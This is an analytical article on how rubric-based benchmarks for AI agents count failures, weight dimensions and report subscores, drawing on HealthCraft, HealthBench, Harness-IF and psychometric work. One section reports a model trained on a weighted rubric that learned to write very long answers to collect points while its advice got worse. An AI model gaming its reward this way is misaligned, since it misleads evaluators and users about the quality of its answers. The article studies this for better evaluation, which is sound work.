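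| Category | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 50 | 35 | −30% |
| Clinical reasoning | 252 | 149 | −41% |
| Action execution | 87 | 68 | −22% |
| Documentation | 111 | 98 | −12% |
| Total | 500 | 350 | −30% |

GPT-5.5 does better on documentation here, but its advantage is smaller than on everything else, so documentation makes up a larger share of its remaining failures. This ordering holds whatever the true totals are, because both models faced the same checkpoints. When the tasks are the same, shares can therefore show where one model's advantage over another is largest, but not that a model got worse at anything.

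Two of the paper's explanations have this problem. Liu and colleagues report that action-execution failures "remain stable across all models" and infer that the difficulty is largely independent of a model's ability. The roughly stable figure is action execution's share of each model's failures, which ranges from 14.3% to 20.6%. If a stronger model has fewer failures in total and the same share of them in action execution, it also has fewer action-execution failures.

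Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why documentation makes up a larger share of strong models' failures. They suggest that strong models attempt fuller notes and lose marks for omissions, which weak models avoid by writing very little. But a very short note should fail a checkpoint that requires a complete one. A simpler explanation seems to be that strong models have reduced their reasoning failures more than their documentation failures, which raises documentation's share of the failures that remain.

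### What the reasoning failures consisted of

Liu and colleagues divided each category into finer subtypes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the clinical-reasoning failures were incomplete reasoning or near misses. In these, the agent was on the right track but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Wrong conclusions were rare in both models.

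Each of the other categories also had one dominant subtype. In most action execution failures, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. In most data retrieval failures, it had not made the necessary query. Most documentation failures followed from errors earlier in the run.

Comparing the two models supports the same reading. GPT-5.5 was more reliable at covering every item on a required list, such as a set of laboratory tests, and at quoting the record accurately. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record, for example by saying a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that was on the medication list. GPT-5.5 also made more tool calls per task (41.9 versus 25.2). Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5's lead does not come from better clinical knowledge.

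That makes "clinical reasoning" a misleading name for the largest category, at least in these two models. The subtypes suggest that the agent needs something like a checklist to go through before finishing, which would be much cheaper to try than training it on more medicine. A developer who saw only the 50.4% might choose the training instead.

### What counts as one failure

Rates and shares both depend on whether rubric authors put many requirements into a single criterion or give each its own. The documentation checkpoint in the adrenal task requires seven elements, including the cause of the disease, the current doses and a follow-up plan. Suppose an agent includes each element 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then fails the checkpoint in about 30% of runs by missing at least one element. If each element were a separate criterion, each would have a failure rate of 5%.

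The failure share would hardly change, because seven criteria that each fail 5% of the time produce 0.35 failures per run and the single checkpoint produces 0.30. Rates remove the effect of having many criteria, but they are more sensitive than shares to how finely an author divides the requirements. Comparing rates is most convincing when the criteria in each dimension are similar in size.

The problem is worse when evaluators count events within a run. In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited their own entry to a competition on choosing treatments. Over 2,079 questions, they found 342,515 tool calls that failed because a required input was missing, more than 99% of all failed tool calls.

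That is about 165 such errors per question, yet the agent had an accuracy of 69.6% on the competition's hidden test set. Either the errors were concentrated in a minority of questions, perhaps because the agent kept repeating the same malformed call, or the agent often reached the right answer despite them. The total doesn't show which happened, but the number of questions with at least one missing input would help, as would the agent's accuracy on those questions compared with the rest.

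The 99% is a share of failed calls, so it also leaves out every fault that does not produce an error message. For example, Demirhan and colleagues found that when a question appeared more than once, the agent gave a different answer letter in 154 of 155 repeats. Fixing the inputs of tool calls might not fix this inconsistency, and they recommend checking both the inputs and the consistency of answers to repeated questions.

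Evaluators who count criteria must still decide whether tasks with more criteria should count for more. Suppose an agent fails four of eight sequencing criteria on one task and neither of the two on another. Pooling the criteria gives a failure rate of 40% (4 of 10), while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 25%. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents on questions with varying numbers of checkpoints, averages within each question first so that every question counts equally. Huang and colleagues pool their coding verdicts but average by case in a separate test on non-coding work. Evaluators should state which method they used, because pooling describes the typical criterion and averaging describes the typical task.

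### Criteria that do not apply

Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. The sepsis rubric, for example, requires a second lactate test if the first comes back high. If the first result is normal, the agent can neither meet nor fail the criterion. An evaluator can count it as met, count it as failed, or leave it out.

Huang and colleagues' 37,616 verdicts exclude 2,320 in which the agent had no opportunity to follow the rule and 168 in which it followed the rule partly. Counting the 2,320 as met would lower the overall failure rate from 22.4% to 21.1%, while counting them as failed would raise it to 26.9%. That 5.8-point difference is larger than the three-point gap between rules that require an action and rules that forbid one.

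Leaving out runs where a criterion does not apply is usually the most sensible choice, but it can favour agents that do little. If an agent gives no antibiotic in a run, it cannot give one too early, so the sequencing criterion does not apply to that run. A less active agent's sequencing failure rate is therefore based on fewer, and possibly easier, runs than a more active agent's.

One remedy is to compare models only where all of them received a clear verdict. In *Harness-IF*, this leaves 2,430 of 3,342 combinations of task, round and rule, or 72.7%. This makes the comparison fair, but it drops any criterion that even one weak agent failed to reach.

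Benchmarks must also choose whether to exclude whole runs or count them as failures. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software environments, excludes runs that end in an error in the harness or the model provider's service. If more than 10% of an agent's runs end this way, its results are considered invalid. *InclusionMed* counts invalid runs as failures if they remain after retries, and does the same for timeouts. An agent with an unreliable connection would therefore look worse on *InclusionMed* than on *FDE-Bench*.

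### Intervals that respect clustering

Small differences in *Harness-IF* can be uncertain even with 37,616 verdicts, because the verdicts come from only 60 tasks and those on the same task tend to go the same way. A hard task is hard on every attempt, so a third attempt adds less information than a new task would.

*TxBench-PP* (2026) tested agents three times on each of 100 tasks from early-stage drug research. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 with Pi, passed 178 of 300 attempts, or 59.3%. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53.8% to 64.9%. The published interval, calculated across tasks, is 51.1% to 67.6%, about 1.5 times as wide. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) also reports a typical ratio of about 1.5, for 15 tasks with five attempts each.

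The size of the correction depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how similar the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With m equally correlated results in each cluster, the interval widens by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, the correlation between attempts at the same task (ρ) was 0.48. With three attempts per task, the interval would be 1.4 times as wide as if the attempts were independent.

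Evaluators can use a cluster bootstrap instead of this formula. *ClawsBench* averages the attempts at each task, then draws tasks at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original set, and takes the mean of their averages. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the means as the interval. For a failure share, evaluators would draw each task together with all its verdicts and recompute the share each time.

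The right cluster is sometimes larger than a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which measures the unwanted side effects of agents' actions, has 201 tasks generated from 47 templates. It resamples templates because tasks from the same template share a structure, and it draws the same templates for both models when comparing two. *FDE-Bench* likewise groups its tasks into 14 families for its significance tests. With so few clusters, even a correctly calculated interval is only approximate.

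Clustering also matters for the three-point gap in *Harness-IF* between rules that require something and rules that forbid something. If all the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be 3.0 ± 1.0 points, which excludes zero. But each pairing of a rule with a task can produce 36 verdicts, from 12 models and three rounds. A correlation of ρ = 0.23 within these groups would triple the width of the interval, which would then include zero. The correlation may well be that high, since Huang and colleagues found that the models largely agree on which rules are hard. The data are therefore compatible with agents being no more prone to omission than to excess, even though omissions make up 77.1% of the failures.

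## What dimension weights mean

Shares and rates count every failed criterion equally. Many rubrics give each dimension a weight, a number for how much that dimension is meant to count. A weight of 0.25 on correctness could mean that correctness determines a quarter of the score, that a quarter of the criteria are about correctness, or only that the rubric's author cares more about correctness than about documentation. Readers have to check the scoring formula to find out which.

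### HealthCraft's six weights

HealthCraft, Dent's emergency-medicine benchmark, assigns each of its 2,255 criteria to one of six weighted dimensions, but the scoring formula does not use the weights. The agent works in a simulated emergency department with 24 tools, on 195 tasks in six categories that range from looking up information to multi-step workflows. Each task has between eleven and twelve criteria on average.

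| Dimension | Stated weight | Approximate share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.25 | 25% |
| Completeness | 0.20 | 20% |
| Safety | 0.20 | 20% |
| Protocol adherence | 0.15 | 15% |
| Documentation quality | 0.10 | 10% |
| Temporal sequencing | 0.10 | 10% |

Dent also marks 515 criteria as safety-critical. These include the whole safety dimension and, judging by the approximate shares, about 64 criteria from other dimensions. The reward is the gated average from the sepsis example, which is the share of criteria met, or zero if any safety-critical criterion fails. The pass rate follows the all-criteria rule. Neither the reward nor the pass rate uses the six dimension weights.

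Dent left weights out of the reward because, in his view, otherwise competent performance cannot make up for a lethal error in emergency medicine. He argued that weights would let an agent offset a safety failure with points from elsewhere. This argument seems too strong, because a weighted average behind the same gate would give a dangerous run zero just as reliably.

Dent intends the weights as "an analytical lens" for sorting errors after scoring, and gives the example of a hypothetical model that satisfies completeness but fails temporal sequencing on 80% of multi-step tasks. The paper has no table of actual failures by dimension. Sorting errors this way requires only the dimension labels, and Dent does not explain what numerical weights such as 0.25 or 0.10 would add.

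Two models each attempted every task three times, for 585 runs per model. Newer models have since replaced both. These results date from after Dent fixed several software bugs that had distorted earlier results.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Tasks passed in at least one of three runs | 37.9% | 24.6% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 13.8% | 3.1% |
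| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |
| Runs with a safety-critical failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |

Claude failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of its runs and failed only non-safety-critical criteria in another 47.7%, for a total failure rate of 75.2%. GPT-5.4 failed only non-safety-critical criteria in 53.4% of its runs. For each model, these runs make up more than three fifths of all failed runs.

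### The number of criteria as a hidden weight

An average over criteria has weights of its own. If n_d of a task's n criteria belong to dimension d, and the agent meets a fraction m_d of them, the average is:

average = Σ (n_d / n) × m_d

Each dimension counts in proportion to its number of criteria. In HealthCraft, these proportions roughly match the stated weights, so for runs that clear the gate, the average reward is close to what it would be if Dent had put the weights into the formula. An agent can already make up for a badly timed antibiotic with a well-written note, unless the timing criterion is safety-critical.

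The two columns match so closely that the shares may be design targets instead of counts. The paper gives only approximate shares and refers readers to a script in the released code for exact numbers. The shares also describe the whole benchmark. A single task may have no sequencing criteria, so sequencing would have zero weight in that task.

Hidden weights change whenever someone edits the rubric. Suppose an author splits each of the roughly 451 completeness criteria into two. Completeness then makes up a third of the criteria instead of a fifth and has more influence on the reward, even though its stated weight is still 0.20.

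### Weight multiplied by failure rate

A natural way to use the weights in an error analysis is to multiply each one by the dimension's failure rate. Suppose an agent fails 10% of correctness criteria and 25% of temporal-sequencing criteria:

correctness: 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025

temporal sequencing: 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025

With HealthCraft's approximate counts, the agent would fail about 56 of 564 correctness criteria and 56 of 226 sequencing criteria. It fails sequencing criteria two and a half times as often, but a chart of weighted failures would show the two dimensions tied. Because the weights match each dimension's share of the criteria, multiplying the failure rate by the weight gives the dimension's share of failures on a different scale.

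The product measures how much the plain average would rise if the agent stopped failing a dimension, which is 2.5 points out of 100 in both cases, but not how hard that would be. All the sequencing failures might come from one habit, such as ordering antibiotics before cultures, while the correctness failures come from 56 unrelated slips. The reverse could also be true, and both products would still be 0.025. An author chooses the weights before any agent attempts the tasks, so the weights cannot contain information about why an agent failed.

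### When one failure fails the run

Under the all-criteria rule, stated weights don't affect whether a run passes, because missing any criterion fails the run, whether it concerns documentation or correctness. The pass rate does depend heavily on the number of criteria. If a task has eleven criteria and the agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.9¹¹ of its runs, or 31%. To pass 90% of runs, it would have to meet each criterion about 99% of the time.

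Independence is a strong assumption. If all eleven criteria always failed together, the agent would pass 90% of its runs. If the failures were spread so that every run had at least one, it would pass none. The failure rate in each dimension would be the same in all of these cases.

HealthCraft's results fall between the extremes. In the runs that cleared the gate, Claude met about 87% of the criteria (its average reward divided by the share of runs that cleared, 0.634 / 0.725). If the eleven or twelve criteria per task were independent, about 21% of those runs would meet all of them, but 34% did. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding figures are 11% and 19%. Failures therefore seem to cluster in some runs or tasks, leaving others with none.

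The rule also makes the value of an improvement depend on how often the agent meets the other criteria. In the example with eleven criteria, perfecting one of them raises the pass rate from 31% to 35%. If the agent met each criterion only half the time, perfecting one would raise the pass rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, so a developer could fix a dimension completely and see almost no change.

On HealthCraft's 33 multi-step workflows, Claude passed 1.0% of runs and GPT-5.4 passed none. The paper also reports that neither model ever passed 21 of these tasks, but 1.0% of 99 runs is one pass, which would leave 32 tasks that neither model passed. Dent attributes the low pass rates to the safety gate, because these workflows contain many safety-critical decisions, such as checks before a transfer, and one error reduces the reward to zero.

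The gate explains the zero rewards but not the near-zero pass rate, because it is not part of the pass rule. A safety-critical failure also fails a run under the all-criteria rule, but these failures were probably not the only obstacle. The agents met 40% to 60% of the criteria on these tasks on average, and safety-critical criteria make up 23% of the whole benchmark. If the proportion is similar here, an agent that met 60% of the criteria and failed every safety-critical one would still have missed another 17%, or about two criteria per task. Counting the runs that failed only safety-critical criteria would show how much those failures mattered.

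### Points that enter the score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, puts its weights directly into the score. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and *TheraAgent* (2026), which reuses part of it, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed. The model only has to write the next reply, so HealthBench tests answers and not agents. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official formula for one conversation:

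score = Σ w_j z_j / Σ w_j (the lower sum covers positive w_j only)

Here w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the answer does what the criterion describes. The benchmark score is the mean over conversations.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example from a test of their company's medical assistant. A user asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling.

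| Criterion | Points | Does it apply? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses for the clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The points sum to −3 and the maximum is 25, so the official formula gives −0.12. The same answer with a call for help at the start would have 17 points and score 0.68. That one sentence raises the score by 0.80, twice the 0.40 from its positive criterion alone, because one criterion adds 10 points for including it and another deducts 10 for leaving it out.

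The denominator also affects the weights. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print divides by the sum of all points regardless of sign, which is 35 here, so a perfect answer would score only 0.71. Every conversation counts equally, so the weight of a point depends on how many other points its conversation has. In another of their examples, about a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis, two criteria are worth 5 points each, and an answer that misses the one about emergency referral loses half the score. In the haemophilia case, 5 points would be a fifth of the maximum.

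HealthBench also labels its criteria with five dimensions, which it calls axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The formula has no separate weight for each axis, so how much accuracy counts in a conversation depends on the points assigned to that conversation's accuracy criteria.

### Grouping 32 criteria into four

In a weighted sum, points gained on one criterion can offset points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what can happen when a model trains on such a sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to write answers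 about four times as long, which earned easy points but made the main advice harder to find. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which warned against a wordy emergency referral.

The researchers' remedy is to group the criteria into a few dimensions that an answer must satisfy as a whole. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points in total, become four dimensions:

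| Dimension | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a possible emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Covers the likely and dangerous causes | 118 | 51% |
| Describes the expected examination and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Communicates clearly | 20 | 9% |

An answer earns a dimension's points only if it meets all of the criteria in that dimension and avoids a stated fault, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent. If q_i is 1 when an answer complies with criterion i, and W_k is the sum of the points in dimension k, ignoring minus signs, the score without these added faults is:

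score = Σ W_k × (product of q_i in dimension k) / Σ W_k

This method applies the all-criteria rule within each dimension and takes a weighted average across dimensions. The weights still come from adding up points. Covering the causes counts twice as much as recognising an emergency because the original checklist had more points for causes, even if nobody decided that causes were twice as important.

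Training on the grouped score gave 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well above the 26.0 from training on the plain sum but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The researchers also kept the criteria separate and changed their weights. They tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate ones, and penalised needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% of the positive points to about 38%. The resulting model scored 25.3, no better than before. Grouping the original criteria without rewording or reweighting them gave a score of 34.9.

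So in this experiment, how the researchers combined the criteria mattered much more than the weights. However, they tried only one alternative set of weights, on small models giving single replies. All-or-nothing scoring was not essential, since a version with partial credit within each dimension scored 36.3.

### Stated and effective weights

Statisticians have studied the gap between a weight and its effect in composite indicators, which combine several measures into one number, as university rankings do. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, begin with a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a weight of one third each. If publications vary much more between people than the other two measures, they largely determine who comes out on top. With uncorrelated measures and variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications account for seven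 ninths of the variance in the total score, and the other two for one ninth each. (A 2011 draft gives 1/63 for each of the other two, but the three fractions must sum to one.)

For a total score y = Σ w_i x_i, psychometricians define the effective weight of component i as:

ε_i = cov(w_i x_i, y) / V(y)

V is the variance across the people or runs being scored, and cov is the covariance. The effective weights sum to one. If the components are uncorrelated, each effective weight is proportional to w_i² V(x_i), so a component on which everyone scores the same has an effective weight of zero, whatever its stated weight.

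The correctness and sequencing example shows how far the possible measures diverge. Suppose each dimension is a single yes-or-no verdict and the two are uncorrelated. A verdict with failure rate r has variance r(1 − r).

| Measure | Correctness | Temporal sequencing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 25% | 1 to 2.5 |
| Average points lost | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 to 1 |
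| Contribution to variance | 0.0056 | 0.0019 | 3 to 1 |

Correctness has three times as much influence as sequencing on which runs score higher, even though the agent loses the same number of points on each.

Effective weights can be negative and assume straight-line relationships, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure called the main effect:

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y)

E(y | x_i) is the average total score among cases with a given value of x_i. The main effect is the fraction of the variance in y that would disappear, on average, if x_i were held fixed. These fractions can sum to more than one when the components are correlated.

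When Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to real rankings, the stated weights rarely matched the measured importance. The ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% in a 2008 university ranking but accounted for only 9% of the total importance. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four components had weights from 11% to 33%, yet each had a main effect of roughly 0.8. The components were so strongly correlated that they ranked countries in much the same order, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic". Adjusting the weights often couldn't fix such mismatches, because for four of the five indices they tried, matching the stated importance would have required negative weights.

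Dimensions in an agent rubric could easily be correlated in the same way, because a run that goes badly wrong tends to miss criteria in several dimensions. Evaluators can check this if they have each run's score on each dimension.

The main effect also applies to scoring rules that are not weighted sums, including HealthCraft's safety gate. Claude's reward was zero in 27.5% of runs and averaged 0.874 in the rest. This split alone produces a variance of 0.152. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.634 can have a variance of at most 0.634 × 0.366, or 0.232. Whether a run cleared the gate therefore accounts for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's reward, although safety's stated weight is 0.20. The same calculation gives at least 61% for GPT-5.4.

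A criterion with a low effective weight can still be important. Dent later added ten tasks that test restraint, such as not ordering a head scan for a child with a minor injury. In 60 pilot runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 met 96.2% of the criteria that forbade an action and 89.9% of those that required one. At these rates, a criterion that forbids an action has about 40% of the variance of one that requires an action, so it does less to separate good runs from bad. But in four of six runs on one task, the agent started insulin, which can push blood sugar dangerously low, for a patient whose blood sugar was normal and whose acidosis came from alcohol and starvation.

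## What differences between dimensions show about an agent

Suppose an agent passes 40% of its runs, and meets 95% of the criteria about finding information but only 50% of those about calculating with it. The breakdown shows its developer which failures to read first and which skill to test separately. Grouping criteria also makes the figures less noisy. An agent may fail one criterion twice by chance, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain a wide gap between two groups of several hundred criteria that appears in every model.

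### Measurement and analysis in a physics laboratory

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap. Its benchmark has 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics, in which the agent controls virtual instruments that replay data from real experiments. In one task, the agent must vary the current through a sample at several temperatures, then fit curves to the voltages to find the superconducting transition temperature. Ten configurations of model, harness and reasoning effort each attempted every task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs.

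The researchers divided the criteria into measurement (finding the instruments, collecting data, running code and making basic plots) and analysis (extracting quantities, choosing formulas and interpreting the physics). Every configuration met 70% to 83% of the measurement criteria but 28% to 46% of the analysis criteria, so the best analysis score was 24 points below the worst measurement score. Analysis criteria make up 76% of the total, so they would account for most failures even if agents met both kinds at the same rate, but their number cannot explain the difference in rates.

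GPT-4o-mini, a language model, assigned the criteria to the two groups. As a check, the researchers repeated the split with lists of keywords, and the results changed by at most one or two percentage points. This check is weaker than it looks because the published rule labels a criterion only if it contains words from one list and none from the other. "Extracts the transition temperature from the fit" would get no label, because "temperature" is on the measurement list and "extract" and "fit" are on the analysis list. The agreement between the two methods therefore mainly covers clear-cut criteria. Still, moving some borderline criteria would probably not close a gap this wide.

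Cai and colleagues tested whether the agents need to learn more physics by giving nine of the configurations clean reference data and taking away the instruments. The share of analysis criteria met rose by an average of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24 to 28). Claude Opus 4.6 went from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-codex went from 44% to 81%. No configuration had met more than 83% of the measurement criteria, so for these two models the gap between measurement and analysis almost disappeared.

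Much of the failure under "analysis" therefore came from the rest of the session, such as the long context, the effort of using tools, or poor choices about what to measure. The experiment changed all of these at once, along with the data and the judge's instructions, so it can't separate their effects. Still, the researchers knew to run the experiment only because they had grouped the criteria by dimension.

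### Triage in PatientAgentBench

In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient talks to an agent that can book appointments, request prescriptions and contact doctors. Ten models handled the same 1,200 scenarios. Two judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, guided by 102 criteria that apply to every conversation. An average of 3 or more counted as a pass. Here are seven of the ten models.

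| Model | Overall score | Safety passes | Workflow passes | Triage passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.25 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.78 | 91% | 89% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 91% | 93% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.40 | 79% | 72% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.10 | 56% | 58% | 32% |

Triage means finding out how urgent a patient's problem is and recommending the right level of care. All the models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient with a complicated medical history asked for something routine, such as a refill, because they often processed the request without asking any clinical questions. A developer who looked only at task completion, where every model passed at least 93% of conversations, would have missed this.

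The two Gemini models provide the best evidence that a dimension can reveal something about a particular agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more conversations than Gemini 3 Flash on safety and workflow but far fewer on triage. Difficult triage criteria or strict judges would lower both models' scores but would not easily reverse their ranking.

Comparing two dimensions within one model is riskier. On the 75 conversations that clinicians also scored, the judges were 0.95 points stricter than the clinicians on safety and 0.22 points more lenient on task completion. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.18 on safety and 4.84 on task completion, but the judges' uneven strictness alone could explain that gap. The judges also gave a default score of 4 when a conversation offered little chance to show a skill, so a dimension that rarely comes up can look like a strength.

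Vatanparvar and colleagues call triage the most discriminating dimension because the models' pass rates on it range over 56 percentage points. The models' average scores, however, differ more on safety (by 1.50 points) than on triage (by 1.22). Triage scores cluster around the pass mark, so a small difference in score changes many verdicts. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are also the two top-ranked agents, which is a possible conflict of interest. The judges did not see the models' names, but they may still have favoured their own style.

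The researchers then used the dimension scores and the judges' explanations to redesign the agent. They added principles for clinical screening and safety to its instructions and kept the same model. The overall score rose by 0.21, and pass rates reached nearly 99% on every dimension. This is a strong practical argument for grouping by dimension, though comparing this redesign with one made without the dimension scores would show how much the scores contributed.

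### Harder tasks built from failure categories

Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (*ART*, 2026) used failure categories to design a new test. They began with failures on MedAgentBench, a Stanford benchmark in which agents carry out clinicians' instructions in a simulated record system. The three main kinds were retrieving the wrong value or none, miscalculating a figure such as a 24-hour average, and misapplying a threshold, as in "order potassium if the level is low". They then generated 200 new tasks for each kind from patient data and gave them to two models from 2024.

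| Tasks | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, before the prompt change | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval, after the prompt change | 100% | 100% |
| Averages over time | 28% | 64% |
| Thresholds | 32% | 38% |

The prompt change was an explicit instruction to sort by date. Before it, Claude did worse on retrieval than on averages, and a developer might have concluded that it was seriously weak at searching records. The category helped the researchers find the fault, but the failure rate did not show how hard it would be to fix. Mantravadi and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining failures could likewise come from poor use of tools instead of weak reasoning.

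The table also shows a difference between the models that a single total would not show. Claude was 36 points better than GPT-4o-mini on averages but only 6 points better on thresholds. With 200 tasks per category, chance is unlikely to explain that contrast.

Some of the original threshold failures may not have been the agents' fault. In nine reported cases, agents judged potassium readings of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL to be "not low". Those numbers and units look like normal magnesium levels, in which case the agents would have been right.

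### The hierarchy of agentic capabilities

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, that failures follow an order. They tested twelve models on 150 customer-support tasks in CoreCraft, the simulated computer-parts retailer, and sorted the failures into five levels of competence, from basic to advanced.

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
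| 1. Tool use | Nova 1 Pro searched for support tickets using "gold", a loyalty tier, as the customer's ID. |
| 2. Planning | Two models searched for orders using a product's name as its ID, without looking up the ID first. |
| 3. Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro found nothing under "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. |
| 4. Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024 when the task asked for 2025. |
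| 5. Common sense | GPT-5 did not recognise a refund request as a return, although the customer had written that the package had arrived. |

According to the researchers, weak models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2, and strong models at levels 4 and 5. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks. If the order is real, a model's typical failures show what it should learn next. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that, in training, rubric criteria can target failures at each level.

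The published evidence for the order is thin. Ritchie and colleagues give examples but leave counting the failures at each level to future work. They accept that the capabilities overlap and that even the best models sometimes make basic tool errors. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. The examples for levels 1 and 2 show nearly the same mistake, in which an agent puts the wrong kind of value into an ID field.

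Weak models also have few chances to fail at the higher levels, because an early error can end a task before common sense matters. Their lack of common-sense failures is therefore not evidence that they have common sense. A proper test would measure each model's success at each level, counting only the tasks where it reached that level. If the hierarchy holds, a model that does well at one level should also do well at every level below it.

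If agents' failures followed a perfect hierarchy, an agent's total score would be enough to work out its level, and separate dimension scores would add nothing. Suppose a school test moves from addition to multiplication to long division, and every pupil gets stuck at some point and misses everything after it. A pupil's total would then show where that happened, without separate scores for the three topics. Dimension scores add information about an agent only when it departs from the usual pattern, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does on triage.

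The laboratory agents seem to differ very little from it. Cai and colleagues found that their configurations "differ mainly in failure rate, not failure type".

### Haberman's test for subscores

Dimension scores are like the subscores that exams often report, such as separate marks for mathematics and science. Educational testers have a way to check whether a subscore adds anything to the total. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) proposed guidelines for deciding when to report subscores.

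A subscore is an estimate of a person's true subscore, which is roughly the average they would get over many equivalent versions of the exam. The total score can also be used to estimate the true subscore. Luck affects the total less because it draws on more questions, but many of those questions are about other subjects. A subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does.

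The comparison depends on reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. A reliability of 1 means that luck plays no part. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, derive the condition as:

r_s > ρ² × r_x

Here r_s is the reliability of the subscore, r_x is the reliability of the total, and ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The right-hand side equals the squared correlation between the true subscore and the observed total. The left-hand side is the fraction of the variation in true subscores that the observed subscore accounts for, and the right-hand side is the fraction that the observed total accounts for.

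Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.60 and the total has a reliability of 0.90. If the true correlation is 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.95² × 0.90, or 0.81. This is above 0.60, so the total is the better predictor of the skill the subscore is supposed to measure. If the true correlation is 0.70, the right-hand side is 0.70² × 0.90, or 0.44, and the subscore is the better predictor. The two are equally good at a correlation of about 0.82.

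Many real subscores fail this test. Sinharay and colleagues analyse an exam for primary-school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only the mathematics subscore passes, with a reliability of 0.85, while the total score accounts for 0.76 of the variation in true mathematics scores. The science subscore fails because its reliability is 0.72, while the total accounts for 0.79 of the variation in true science scores. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied the test to 25 exams and found that 16 had no subscore worth reporting. As a rough guide, a subscore needs about 20 questions to pass, and its correlation with the other subscores must be below about 0.85 after correcting for unreliability.

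Subscores based on few questions can easily mislead. Sinharay and colleagues made three equivalent ten-question science tests from the teachers' exam. Of the 6,035 people who scored in about the bottom quarter on one version, 34% scored above that level on the second and 49% on the third. Someone using the first version to assign extra science lessons would have picked many of the wrong people. Agent rubrics can have only one or two criteria per dimension in each task, so evaluators need to combine scores from many tasks.

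### The halo effect

The judge can also make dimension scores resemble the total through the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences several ratings. For example, a judge impressed by a well-written handover note might rate the accuracy of its doses too generously. The two scores then rise together even if writing and dosing are unrelated skills, and a dimension may fail Haberman's test even though a more careful judge could have distinguished it from the others.

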